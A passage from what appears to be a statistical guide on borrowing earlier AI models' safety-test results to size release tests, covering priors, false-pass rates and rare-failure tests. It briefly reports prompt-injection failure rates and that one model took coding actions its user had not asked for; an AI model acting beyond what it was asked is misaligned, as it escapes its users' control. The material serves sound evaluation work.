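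OpenAI's results on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while using a tool, seem well suited to measuring τ around a trend. On attacks through search and function calls, GPT-5.1 failed 57.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 43.2%, GPT-5.4 30.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 9.0%. There is no figure for GPT-5.5. The log-odds of failure fell by 0.58, then 0.56, then 1.48 over two releases, which averages about 0.66 per release across the whole series. Measured around zero, τ is 0.76 and the cap in the running example would be 87 items. Measured around the trend, τ is 0.12 and the cap rises to about 3,600.

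That increase rests on three observed changes and the assumption that the trend will continue. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its prompt-injection tests came from the same data as its training, so they did not show how well a model would resist new attacks. The steady decline may therefore mostly reflect how thoroughly each model was trained on similar attacks, which is a reason to doubt the increase.

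Other trends have reversed. In the table of reasoning models, failures on self-harm fell from 7.4% to 3.9% and then to 1.3%. Continuing the average change would have predicted 0.5% for GPT-5.5, but it failed 8.3% of the time. New models have also not always been safer than the ones before them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from users and human testers, but in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for.

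A developer should therefore not lower the centre of the prior because of an expected improvement. Doing so would make the new model more likely to pass but would not by itself reduce the number of items needed, because the centre does not appear in the sample-size formula. Measuring τ around zero is also safer, because it treats a steady improvement as extra variation and so reduces the amount borrowed from earlier models.

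A worsening trend should be treated the opposite way, by raising the prior's centre. Failures on violent-crime requests rose from 2.5% with GPT-5.2 to 6.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an average increase of 0.34 in log-odds per release over three releases. If the running example's predecessor had followed the same trend, the prior's centre should move from 2% to about 2.8%. With τ kept at 0.5, uncertainty in the trend would also reduce the number of borrowed items from 185 to 142.

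## Combining several earlier models

A developer that has run the same test on five successive models has 10,000 old items, and a prior built from only the last 2,000 leaves out most of them. Two published rules merge several sources into one prior, but both would lead to far too much borrowing when the sources are successive models.

### A weighted average of predictions

Both rules begin by treating each source as if it were the only one. Source k gets its own prior, with centre mₖ and variance ξₖ², exactly as a single predecessor would. Zheng and colleagues then treat the new model's parameter as a weighted average of these separate predictions. If the weights pₖ add up to 1, the merged prior has

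centre = Σ pₖmₖ and variance = Σ pₖ²ξₖ².

Each source's weight pₖ is proportional to exp(−wₖ²/c), where wₖ is its discrepancy weight and c is a constant that the developer picks. A source therefore counts for less the more the developer doubts it. A large c makes all the pₖ nearly equal, and a c close to zero gives almost all the weight to the least doubted source. Zheng and colleagues recommend a c that is small compared with the w's, and use 0.05.

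Doubt about a source therefore affects the merged prior in two ways. It widens the source's prior, which widens the merged prior, but it also reduces the source's weight, which can make the merged prior narrower again. Whitehead and colleagues show the result for two equally informative sources, each with a sampling variance of 0.1 and a wide part with a variance of 11. If nobody doubts source 2, their settings give the following precisions as doubt about source 1 rises.

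| Discrepancy weight of source 1 | Precision, weighted average | Precision, sum of precisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Source 2 alone has a precision of 10. So under the weighted average, adding a source that the expert doubts only slightly makes the developer much worse off than leaving it out. If the expert's doubt rises from 0.15 to 0.5, the precision triples and the new test gets smaller.

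The problem remains with milder components. Suppose two earlier models have 2,000 items each, and one has a w of 0.5. With the gamma components from Zheng and colleagues' worked example, raising the other model's w from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the number of borrowed items from 72 to 92. At 0.4, the less doubted model has 86% of the weight, so almost all of its error carries into the merged prior. At 0.5, the models have equal weight and their errors partly cancel.

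### The sum of precisions

Whitehead and colleagues replace this rule with one from Winkler's 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. The precision of the merged prior is the sum of the separate precisions, Σ 1/ξₖ², and its centre is the average of the separate centres, weighted by precision.

This is still a weighted average. Only the weights have changed, and they now minimize the variance Σ pₖ²ξₖ². More doubt about a source lowers its precision and therefore the total, as it should (last column of the table). The new weights also account for the number of items in each old test, which the original weights ignore.

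Because these weights minimise the variance, the sum of precisions always borrows at least as much as the weighted average. The difference is tiny when the sources are alike. For the five sets of expert opinion in Zheng and colleagues' vasculitis example, the new trial would need 41.6 patients with the sum and 41.8 with the average. In one of their configurations with divergent sources, the sum raises the precision of the prior by about a third, from 4.4 to 5.9.

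Neither rule widens the prior when the sources disagree. The centres mₖ don't appear in either variance, so for given w's and sampling variances, two predecessors that failed 1% and 10% of their items produce as narrow a prior as two that both failed 2%. Whitehead and colleagues' Alzheimer's example has this problem. The seven old trials found effects from −1.8 to 6.8 points on a memory test, but the merged prior has a 95% range of about 1.2 to 3.5, and five of the seven observed effects lie outside it. A prior for the true effect should be narrower than the scatter of noisy results, but several of these trials were too precise for noise to explain the gap.

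Both variance formulas also assume that the sources' errors are independent. Winkler designed his method for sources with dependent errors, and he warns in his abstract that the combined distribution is "quite sensitive" to dependence. Whitehead and colleagues assume independence for simplicity. They consider this reasonable when the old studies had different patients, and say that Winkler's full method could handle other cases once someone has calculated the correlations between sources.

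Using different patients or test items for each earlier model makes only the sampling errors independent. A prior must account for the error in predicting the new model, and most of that error comes from the change between models. Adding precisions would be right if each earlier model's true log-odds equaled the new model's plus an independent shift. For models released one after another, that assumption reverses the order, because each model's log-odds shift from its predecessor's.

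### Successive models

Suppose instead that each model's true log-odds equal the previous model's plus a random change with variance τ². Call the older model A, the more recent one B and the new one C. B's result differs from C's true log-odds by B's sampling error plus the change from B to C. A's result differs by A's sampling error plus the changes from A to B and from B to C. Both errors include the change from B to C, so if C is much worse than B, both predictions will be too optimistic.

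With 2,000 items for each old model and τ at 0.5, the correct calculation goes forward in time:

1. A's result has a sampling variance of 0.0255. As a prediction of B it has a variance of 0.0255 + 0.25 = 0.2755, or a precision of 3.63.
2. B's own test adds a precision of 39.2, for a total of 42.83 and a variance of 0.0233.
3. The change from B to C adds 0.25, so the prior for C has a variance of 0.2733 and a precision of 3.66.

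Dividing by 0.0196 gives 187 borrowed items. B alone gives 185, so A's 2,000 items save the developer about one and a half new ones. A's results add little to what is known about B from its own test, and they contain no information about the change from B to the new model.

Winkler's approach gives the same answer if the developer accounts for the dependence between the sources. For two sources with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the merged precision is (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)/(v₁v₂ − c²). Here the variances are 0.2755 and 0.5255 and the covariance is the shared 0.25, so the merged precision is again 3.66.

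Setting the covariance to zero gives a very different figure. A careful developer might double A's τ² because A is two releases away from C. A would then be worth 97 items, and the two models together would be worth 282. A developer who treated both models alike would get 370. The full test in the running example has 784 items, so the new test would shrink from 598 items to 502 in the first case or 414 in the second. With 414 items, the predecessors would have 47% of the weight in the final estimate, when they should have 31%.

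The error grows with every model added:

| Predecessors with 2,000 items each | Correct value for successive models | Sum of precisions, τ² growing with age | Sum of precisions, all treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 2 | 187 | 282 | 370 |
| 5 | 187 | 438 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 187 | no limit | no limit |

If five earlier models were treated alike, the formula would give a sample size of zero for the new test. Making τ² larger for older models slows the growth of their summed contribution, but each added model still increases it.

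The weighted average has the same flaw, and for two models treated alike it also gives 370. A very small c can offset the flaw by accident, because nearly all the weight then goes to the model the developer doubts least. If that is the latest model, the answer is close to 185.

Platform trials, in which new treatments join while the trial is under way, have a similar problem with patients recruited early. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, warn that using control patients from earlier in the trial can bias the results if outcomes drift over time. *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* describes a model very close to the chain above, which puts response rates on the log-odds scale and links each period to the ones next to it so that neighbouring periods share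 information. Such models are less common than methods that down-weight the old data. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of 43 articles on borrowing from earlier or outside controls, found that 34 used down-weighting and 11 used regression models, some of which adjust for time.

### Models that scatter around a common level

Older models are more informative if the developer trains each model from scratch instead of building it from the previous one. Suppose the developer uses much the same recipe each time, and each model's true log-odds equal a common level plus an independent deviation with variance σ². The models are then exchangeable, so a model from five releases ago is as informative about the next one as the latest model is.

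For a fair comparison with the chain, the variance between a predecessor and the new model stays at 0.25. Any two models differ by two independent deviations, each with variance σ², so σ² is 0.125. With one predecessor, even a perfectly measured one, both deviations remain and the cap is 204 borrowed items, as before. With unlimited predecessors, the developer would know the common level exactly. Only the new model's own deviation would remain, and the cap would be 1/(0.125 × 0.0196), or about 408.

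So even an unlimited number of earlier models can provide at most twice the maximum information available from one. K predecessors, each with sampling variance s², give a prior with variance σ² + (σ² + s²)/K. With 2,000 items each, two predecessors are worth 255 items and five are worth 329. Adding precisions, which gives 370 and 926, is wrong here too, because the new model's own deviation adds the same error to every prediction.

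Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Their formula, restated in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, applies the correction for families of related prompts to sources instead of items. If the errors of every pair of equally good sources have correlation ρ, any number of those sources is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. Perfectly measured exchangeable models have a ρ of one half, which gives the limit of two.

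Clinical trials show how low the bound can be. Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013) used a method that assumes exchangeability to summarise control groups from multiple sclerosis trials. Nine trials with 1,936 control patients were worth about 45 new patients, while five trials in a more uniform population were worth about 63, even though they had only 412 control patients.

### Telling the two apart

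In a chain, the variance of the difference between two models grows with the number of releases separating them. It is τ² for consecutive models, 2τ² for models two releases apart, and so on. For exchangeable models, the variance is the same however far apart they are. A developer can check which structure fits better by dividing the average squared difference between models two releases apart by the average for consecutive models. The ratio should be about 2 for a chain and about 1 for exchangeable models.

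This comparison reveals little when applied to the failure rates of OpenAI's five reasoning models, used above to estimate τ. The ratio is 2.4 for violent crime, 1.5 for gore, 1.4 for self-harm and 0.8 for sexual content involving minors. Each ratio rests on three overlapping differences over two releases and four over one, so a single structure could easily produce values this far apart. They are therefore weak evidence that violent crime follows a chain and sexual content involving minors doesn't.

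Even ideal data from five models would not settle whether the models are exchangeable or form a chain. Suppose τ is known to be 0.5, the failure rates contain no sampling error, and the developer compares the first model with the last. If the models are exchangeable, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 and will exceed 0.98 in either direction only 5% of the time. If they form a chain, the standard deviation is 1, but the difference will still exceed 0.98 only about a third of the time. Using all five results helps somewhat, but real data also contain sampling error, which makes a chain look more like independent scatter because a result that is too high by chance makes the failure rate seem to rise and then fall back.

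How the developer built the models is usually better evidence for whether to treat them as a chain or as exchangeable. A chain is the natural assumption if each model continues the training of the last or inherits most of its data and safety training. Models fine-tuned separately from one base are closer to exchangeable. Many product lines will mix the two, with a new base every few releases.

A developer who is unsure whether the earlier models form a chain or are exchangeable should assume a chain, because wrongly assuming exchangeability is the much worse mistake. Treating five exchangeable predecessors as a chain means borrowing 187 items instead of 329, so the developer runs 142 more than necessary. If the predecessors form a chain, averaging them as exchangeable with the same τ gives a prior that is counted as 329 items but is worth only 92, about half as much as the latest model alone,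 because its centre is out of date.

### What to use older models for

In a chain, older models are mainly useful for estimating τ, which affects the size of the new test far more than a second predecessor's information about the level does.

Older results also help when the most recent earlier model had only a short test. If B had been tested on 100 items instead of 2,000, its results would be worth 67 borrowed items alone and 119 combined with A's. These figures are rough because 100 items produce only about two failures at a 2% failure rate. If B's results don't qualify, A's can replace them with a doubled τ² and would be worth 97 items, about half as many as B's 2,000-item test.

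If the models are exchangeable, older results inform both the spread and the level, and their effect on the level can matter more than the number of items they save. Suppose four older models each failed 4% of 2,000 items and the latest failed 2% of 2,000. Under a chain, the prior's centre is about 2.1%, because the improvement will probably last. If the models are exchangeable, the latest was an unusually good draw and the centre is 3.5%, not far below the 4% limit. A developer who can't rule out exchangeability should at least calculate the result with both centres before relying on the lower one.

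## Checking how often an unsafe model would pass

All the sample sizes so far were chosen to give a final interval of a set width. Zheng and colleagues say that criteria of this kind maintain only average properties of the posterior. These criteria don't limit how often the test gives the wrong verdict. The most serious wrong verdict in a release test is a false pass, and a developer can calculate its probability before running any items.

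### The false-pass rate at the limit

Suppose the new model passes if the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 4% is at least 95%. In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the posterior mean has to be at least 1.645 posterior standard deviations below the limit. The sample-size formula gives every design in the running example a posterior standard deviation of 0.255, so the model passes if its estimated failure rate, after borrowing, is 2.7% or lower.

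The next step is to find which new results lead to such an estimate. Let P₀ be the precision of the prior, P₁ the precision of the new items and P their sum, and let δ be the distance of 0.714 in log-odds between 2% and 4%. Rearranging the formula for the posterior mean shows that the model passes if its measured log-odds are below the limit by at least

(1.645√P − P₀δ) / P₁.

If the model's true failure rate is exactly 4%, its measured log-odds scatter around the limit with a standard deviation of 1/√P₁. This gives

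false-pass rate = Φ((P₀δ − 1.645√P) / √P₁),

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal curve below z. With τ at 0.5 and 599 new items, P₀ is 3.63, P₁ is 11.74 and P is 15.37. The expression in brackets is (2.59 − 6.45)/3.43 = −1.13, and the false-pass rate is 13%. For a model that still fails 2% of items, like its predecessor, adding δ√P₁ inside the brackets gives the chance of a correct pass.

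| Prior | New items | Highest observed failure rate that passes | Model at 4% passes | Model at 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 784 | 2.7% | 5% | 88% |
| τ = 0.5 | 599 | 2.9% | 13% | 91% |
| τ = 0.3 | 343 | 3.8% | 46% | 96% |
| τ = 0.2 | 6 | any | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

All four tests produce an interval of length 1, so they are equally good by the formula's criterion. But the 343-item test passes a model at the limit almost half the time, and the 6-item test would pass a model that failed all six items.

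These figures use the fixed information of 0.0196 per item. If the developer instead recalculates the information from the observed rate, the false-pass rates are about 5%, 12%, 38% and nearly 100%. An exact calculation is easy because the result is a count of failures. The developer lists every possible count, works out which ones pass, and adds up the probabilities of those counts for a model that fails 4% of the time. The same method works for a full mixture prior.

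A model exactly at the limit is the unsafe model most likely to pass. By the exact calculation, a model that fails 6% of the time would pass the 343-item test less than 3% of the time. The risk of passing an unsafe model therefore comes mostly from models at or slightly above the limit, at least until the new test becomes very small.

It is even quicker to check whether the prior alone would pass the model. With τ at 0.5, the prior gives a 91% probability that the new model is below the limit, so the model still needs favorable new results to pass. With τ at 0.3, that probability is 98%, which is enough to pass, so the new test can only change that pass to a fail. In the running example, the prior alone passes the model whenever τ is below about 0.40.

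The false-pass rate is still too high, at 36%, with the minimum suggested earlier of half the full size, which means 392 new items and a prior worth another 392. The predecessor's 2% result can shift the estimate a lot even with only half the weight.

Borrowing can also make a false pass less likely. If the predecessor had failed 4% of its items, the prior with τ at 0.5 would lower the false-pass rate from 5% to 3%. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes the same pattern in medicine, where optimistic priors make both true and false positives more likely, and pessimistic priors make both less likely. Developers will mostly want to borrow from predecessors with good results, so their priors will usually be optimistic.

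### The same effect in a published simulation

Whitehead and colleagues ran a simulation in which every trial reached a verdict. Its results also show how often the verdict was wrong, although they did not set out to study error rates. They simulated 10,000 trials in each of eight scenarios, which pair four sets of earlier results with a treatment that either worked (a true effect of 1) or did nothing. The third column below is calculated from the priors they list.

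| Earlier results | Patients in the new trial | Probability of benefit from the prior alone | Declared effective when it works | Declared effective when it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 204 | 58% | 49.3% | 2.6% |
| Mixed, with more weight on neutral trials | 186 | 81% | 66.0% | 7.3% |
| Mixed, with more weight on positive trials | 170 | 96% | 88.7% | 29.2% |
| Strong | 112 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 79.8% |

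When the earlier results were strong, a useless treatment was declared effective in four out of five trials. The rule for declaring a treatment effective required a 95% probability of benefit, and the two priors that met that threshold before any new data were added had by far the highest error rates. The design with the most errors also had the smallest sample size, so a planner who looked only at sample size would have preferred it.

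Adapted to this trial, the false-pass formula gives 2.6% for the weak history and 79.5% for the strong one, very close to the simulated values. (The text describing the results prints a futility cutoff of 0.4, but the design uses 1, and only 1 guarantees a verdict.)

### Why a stricter pass rule cancels the saving

Keeping the prior but requiring a higher posterior probability can bring the false-pass rate back to 5%, but it removes the benefit of borrowing from earlier models. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this loss occurs for a wide class of tests.

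The old results are fixed before the new test starts, so any rule that uses them amounts to a list of new results that pass. When the result is a count of failures, the best rule for a given false-pass rate is to pass the model if the count is at or below a set number. No other rule with the same false-pass rate passes safe models more often. Statisticians call this the uniformly most powerful test. Because this rule can be found without the old results, using them can't produce a better one at the same false-pass rate.

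Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of 40 children. The drug is uninteresting if only 20% of patients respond, and in an earlier trial 12 of 40 adults responded. Without the adult data, the trial needs 13 responders to succeed, and the false-positive rate is 4.3%. A power prior that counts each adult as half a child lowers the requirement to 12 responders and raises the false-positive rate to 8.8%. A version that sets the power from the data lowers the requirement to 11, which raises the false-positive rate to about 16% by the same binomial calculation. Raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 97% in the first case, or to 99% in the second, brings the requirement back to 13 responders and makes both tests identical to the one without the adult data.

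A method that borrows only when old and new results agree still has this problem. An ineffective drug sometimes produces a good result by chance, and the method then borrows because the old and new results agree.

In the running example, keeping the false-pass rate at 5% means raising the required probability to 98.2% for the 599-item test and to 99.6% for the 343-item test. A model unchanged at 2% would then pass the two tests 79% and 58% of the time, the same as with no borrowing. To get back to an 88% pass rate, the developer needs all 784 items.

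A test with borrowing can also be described as a test without borrowing that requires a lower probability, which may be the best way to explain borrowing to a release committee. The 599-item test with τ at 0.5 gives the same verdicts as a 599-item test without borrowing that requires a probability of only 87%. For 343 items and τ at 0.3, the equivalent requirement is 54%. A committee that would never accept a 54% requirement on its own should ask why the predecessor's results justify it.

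*Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, describes a planned analysis of the Tigris trial that uses results from an earlier trial favouring the treatment. As a result, a treatment with no effect has more than a 5% chance of appearing beneficial. The article accepts this risk rather than set a stricter threshold, which would cancel the gain from using the earlier results. It says such a prior offers no advantage if controlling this error is the main concern.

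### Can the errors be averaged?

Many Bayesian statisticians reply that the false-pass rate at the limit is the wrong thing to calculate. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, distinguishes the chance of a positive result when a treatment has no effect from the chance that a positive result is wrong. Someone acting on a positive result needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which depends on how common ineffective treatments are.

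*Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"* (Friede and Röver, 2026) adds that it is artificial to hold the old results fixed and also choose the true value freely. If the statistical model is right, the true value has to be reasonably close to the old results. Posterior probabilities are then correct on average over the prior, though not for every true value. With τ at 0.3, for example, only 1.8% of releases should be at or above the 4% limit. The 46% in the table applies to a case that is rare under the prior.

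*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows how to calculate averaged errors, following a proposal by Best and colleagues. The planner works out the error rate for each possible true value and averages these rates over a design prior, which describes the values that are plausible in practice.

If each prior in the running example is exactly right, few of the models that pass would be at or above the limit: 0.6% with τ at 0.5, 0.7% with τ at 0.3, and 0.3% with τ at 0.2. The last figure is low only because the prior makes unsafe models rare. The tests would pass 5%, 34% and nearly all of the unsafe models, respectively.

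The averages therefore depend on τ, which developers usually know only roughly. In the violent-crime series used earlier, four past changes were compatible with a τ from 0.30 to 1.44. Suppose the true τ is 0.5, whatever value the developer assumed. About 87 of 1,000 new models would then be at or above the limit, and the four tests would sort them as follows.

| Test | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that don't pass |
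|---|---|---|
| 784 items, no borrowing | 1 | 221 |
| 599 items, assuming τ = 0.5 | 4 | 178 |
| 343 items, assuming τ = 0.3 | 23 | 87 |
| 6 items, assuming τ = 0.2 | 87 | 0 |

(Counting failures exactly lowers the 23 to about 15 but leaves the order unchanged.)

Compared with the full test, the 343-item test passes 134 more safe models and 22 more unsafe ones. Ignoring the cost of the items, the shorter test is better only if a false pass is less than about six times as bad as holding back a safe model. If τ is 0.3, the break-even ratio rises to about 25. For many dangerous behaviours, a false pass seems far worse than either ratio implies. If a safe model fails, the developer can usually run a longer test, which takes days or weeks, but may be unable to undo the harm from a released unsafe model, or to recall it at all if the weights are public.

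Bayesian decision theory can take into account how bad each error is. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) interprets the threshold as the ratio of the harm of one error to the harm of the other. Allowing a 5% probability that the model is unsafe amounts to treating a false pass as 19 times as bad as a wrongly withheld release. If a false pass is 99 times as bad, the required probability of safety rises to 99%. In the 343-item test, the stricter threshold lowers the false-pass rate from 46% to 13%, but an unchanged model then passes only 76% of the time instead of 96%. The 6-item test would still pass almost everything, because with τ at 0.2 the prior alone gives a 99.7% probability of safety.

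The Bayesian reply holds when everyone trusts the prior, but a release test partly checks whether that trust is justified. Friede and Röver prefer to handle this doubt in the statistical model rather than in the threshold, for instance by adding a parameter for the difference between sources or by using heavy-tailed distributions. A commensurate prior already has such a parameter. In the running example, though, a full mixture prior borrowed more at the 4% limit than the single normal did, so we still need to calculate the false-pass rate when we use a more flexible statistical model.

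### What the FDA asks of borrowing designs

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026, and Friede and Röver still cited it as a draft that October. The guidance is not binding, but it is the most detailed official statement on the subject.

For conventional trials, the FDA almost always expects a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%. It accepts that this limit may not suit trials that borrow, and describes two other ways to set the criterion for success. If the prior accurately summarises what is known, the sponsor (the company running the trial) can argue directly from the posterior probability, for example that a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. Or the sponsor can choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one.

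In return, the FDA asks sponsors who borrow to do considerably more:

- Justify the borrowing, including whether a trial without it would be feasible.
- Fix the prior, the sources and the criterion for success in advance, and explain why any source was left out. The review of evidence has to include results that count against the drug.
- Simulate the trial over a wide range of true effects, including no effect at all, to see what happens when the new data conflict with the prior.
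- Calculate how often the trial would reach correct conclusions under several plausible design priors. The draft says that sponsors should also consider pessimistic ones.
- State how many patients the prior is worth, and plan further analyses with more and less borrowing.
- Compare the design with simpler alternatives, and supply the simulation code.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, similarly reads the draft as demanding explicit justification and evaluation in advance, not merely permitting Bayesian methods.

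The feasibility requirement would rule out borrowing for many release tests. A developer can often run another 185 single prompts in an afternoon, so there is little reason to accept a false-pass rate of 13% to avoid them. Borrowing is easier to defend for agent tasks that take hours each and need a person to read the transcripts.

The draft also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a design borrows, because it makes little sense to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what happens when there is none, and because some methods borrow less when the new results are poor. Both objections are fair, but they concern the rate as a measure of borrowing. The FDA still wants sponsors to discuss the results of simulating a drug with no effect, which give the false-positive rate. In a release test, the equivalent of a drug with no effect is a model at the 4% limit.

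### Setting a cap on false passes

Calderazzo and colleagues propose a compromise that a developer can adapt. The planner sets a maximum error rate in advance, somewhat above the conventional one, and borrows from earlier results only as far as that maximum allows. Their 2025 paper covers trials with two groups. Its companion, *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022), covers a single group, which is closer to a release test. It also considers rules that minimise a weighted sum of the average loss under the prior and the loss exactly at the boundary. Under certain conditions, such a rule is the ordinary Bayesian rule for a prior with some extra probability on the boundary, which in a release test would be a failure rate of exactly 4%.

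In the running example, a cap of 10% on false passes allows the formula to borrow about 134 items, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.6. The new test then needs 650 items instead of 784, and an unchanged model passes 90% of the time. With a cap of 5%, the test needs the full 784 items to reach the planned precision.

Whoever is responsible for the release should choose the cap, not the statistician who wants a smaller test, because the choice depends on the harm that a false pass could do. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* likewise leaves the decision to regulators, case by case, and says that it depends mainly on confidence in the prior. A developer with only a few past releases from which to estimate τ has little basis for such confidence, so a cap close to 5% is the sensible choice.

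## Planning tests for rare failures

A limit of 4% is far too high for some failures. A developer might decide that an agent may delete a user's files without permission on at most 0.1% of tasks. With a limit this low, a good predecessor may have no recorded failures. Suppose the predecessor took 2,999 items and failed none.

The normal formula doesn't work for such a record because it assigns each item zero information when the observed rate is zero, even after 2,999 items without a failure. Adding half a failure and half a success, as before, gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of 0.27%, but adding a tenth of each raises that limit to 1.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact interval to harmful answers. For this record, the exact interval has an upper limit of 0.12%.

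Past releases don't help much in setting τ either, because there are no changes to measure across a series of models without failures. Models that fail occasionally are also hard to tell apart. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% would take about ten times as many.

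### How many clean items a limit requires

If a model fails a share p of items, the chance that n independent items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the developer passes a model only if it has no failures, and wants a model at the limit to pass at most 5% of the time. The test then needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − limit).

The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3 and the bottom is close to minus the limit, so n is about 3 divided by the limit. Conversely, n clean items show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

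The rule is a quick way to interpret published results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. With 95% confidence, its misgrading rate is therefore below 0.11%, which is not quite low enough to show that it meets a limit of 0.1%.

Kaur applied the calculation to eight public safety test suites with 250 to 2,100 items each. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would still produce a clean result.

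| Limit | Clean items needed | Clean result on 520 items | Clean result on 2,100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% | 81% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 98% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough for a limit of 1%, and none is large enough for 0.1%. For a limit of 0.01%, even the largest suite has less than a tenth of the items it needs. The failure rates are assumed rather than measured, so Kaur's result describes what the suites could detect, not how dangerous any model is. The calculations again assume independent items.

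A zero-failure test often rejects safe models. A model that fails 0.05% of items, half the limit, would pass a 2,995-item test only 22% of the time. A model at a tenth of the limit would pass 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises these pass rates to 31% and 92%, but the test then needs about 4,740 items to keep false passes at 5%.

The developer has to choose between these rules before testing. Extending the test from 2,995 items to 4,740 after seeing one failure would raise the false-pass rate to about 7.6%, because a model at the limit would get two chances to pass.

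Some developers can't run 3,000 agent tasks, let alone 30,000. One alternative is to make failures more common. A stricter grader that also flags borderline behaviour raises the measured failure rate, although the limit then has to change too. Deliberate attacks can raise the rate much further. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor.

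The 90% and 10% are invented, and a developer would have to measure them. For the 90%, this means running the campaign against a model known to have the fault. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would be much weaker evidence that a new model is acceptable. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer and the prompts are therefore not independent. Campaigns like this are better suited to checking whether a model has a particular fault than to showing that the model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

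### Borrowing from a predecessor with no failures

Tests for rare failures need so many items that borrowing from earlier models looks most attractive there, but the normal formula fails in the same cases. Beta distributions can replace the normal ones. Beta(a, b) covers failure rates from 0 to 1, and Beta(1, 1) makes every rate equally likely. After k failures in n items, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so zero counts need no correction.

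For Beta(1, b), the probability that the failure rate is at or above the limit is (1 − limit)ᵇ. A developer who starts from Beta(1, 1) and borrows nothing needs 2,994 clean items to get this probability down to 5%, one fewer than before because the starting distribution acts like one clean item. With full pooling, the predecessor's 2,999 clean items turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1, 3000), which already gives a probability of 4.97%, so the developer would not need to test the new model on any items.

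Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the predecessor is irrelevant to the new model. The prior is then an equal mixture of Beta(1, 3000) and a second distribution, and the size of the test depends almost entirely on the second distribution.

If "irrelevant" means that any failure rate is equally likely, 133 clean items are enough. The steps are short:

1. Beta(1, b) gives n clean items an average probability of b/(b + n). For 133 items, this is 3000/3133, or 96%, if the predecessor is relevant and 1/134, or 0.7%, if it isn't.
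2. Both halves started at 50%, so the probability that the predecessor is irrelevant falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 96), or about 0.8%.
3. The probability of a failure rate of 0.1% or more is 4.4% if the predecessor is relevant and 87% if it isn't. Weighting these by 99.2% and 0.8% gives 4.99%.

If "irrelevant" instead means that the new model fails 0.2% of items, a test of 133 items would come out clean 77% of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability that the predecessor is irrelevant only from 50% to 44%, and the chance that the model is over the limit is still 47%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 1,796 clean items.

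| What "irrelevant" means | Probability of "irrelevant" after 133 clean items | Clean items needed | Chance that a model at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate is equally likely | 0.8% | 133 | 88% |
| The rate is 1% | 22% | 413 | 66% |
| The rate is 0.5% | 35% | 758 | 47% |
| Each factor of ten from 0.01% to 100% is equally likely | 30% | about 810 | 44% |
| The rate is 0.2% | 44% | 1,796 | 17% |
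| The rate is exactly 0.1% | 48% | 3,781 | 2% |

Treating every failure rate as equally likely is a strong claim, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It implies a 99.9% chance that an unfamiliar model is over the limit and a 50% chance that it fails more than half of all items. Ten items without a failure make such a model very unlikely, and they reduce the probability that the predecessor's record is irrelevant to 8%. The test has then mostly ruled out very high failure rates that nobody expected, and the predecessor's record dominates the estimate. A very wide alternative caused the same problem in the normal mixture.

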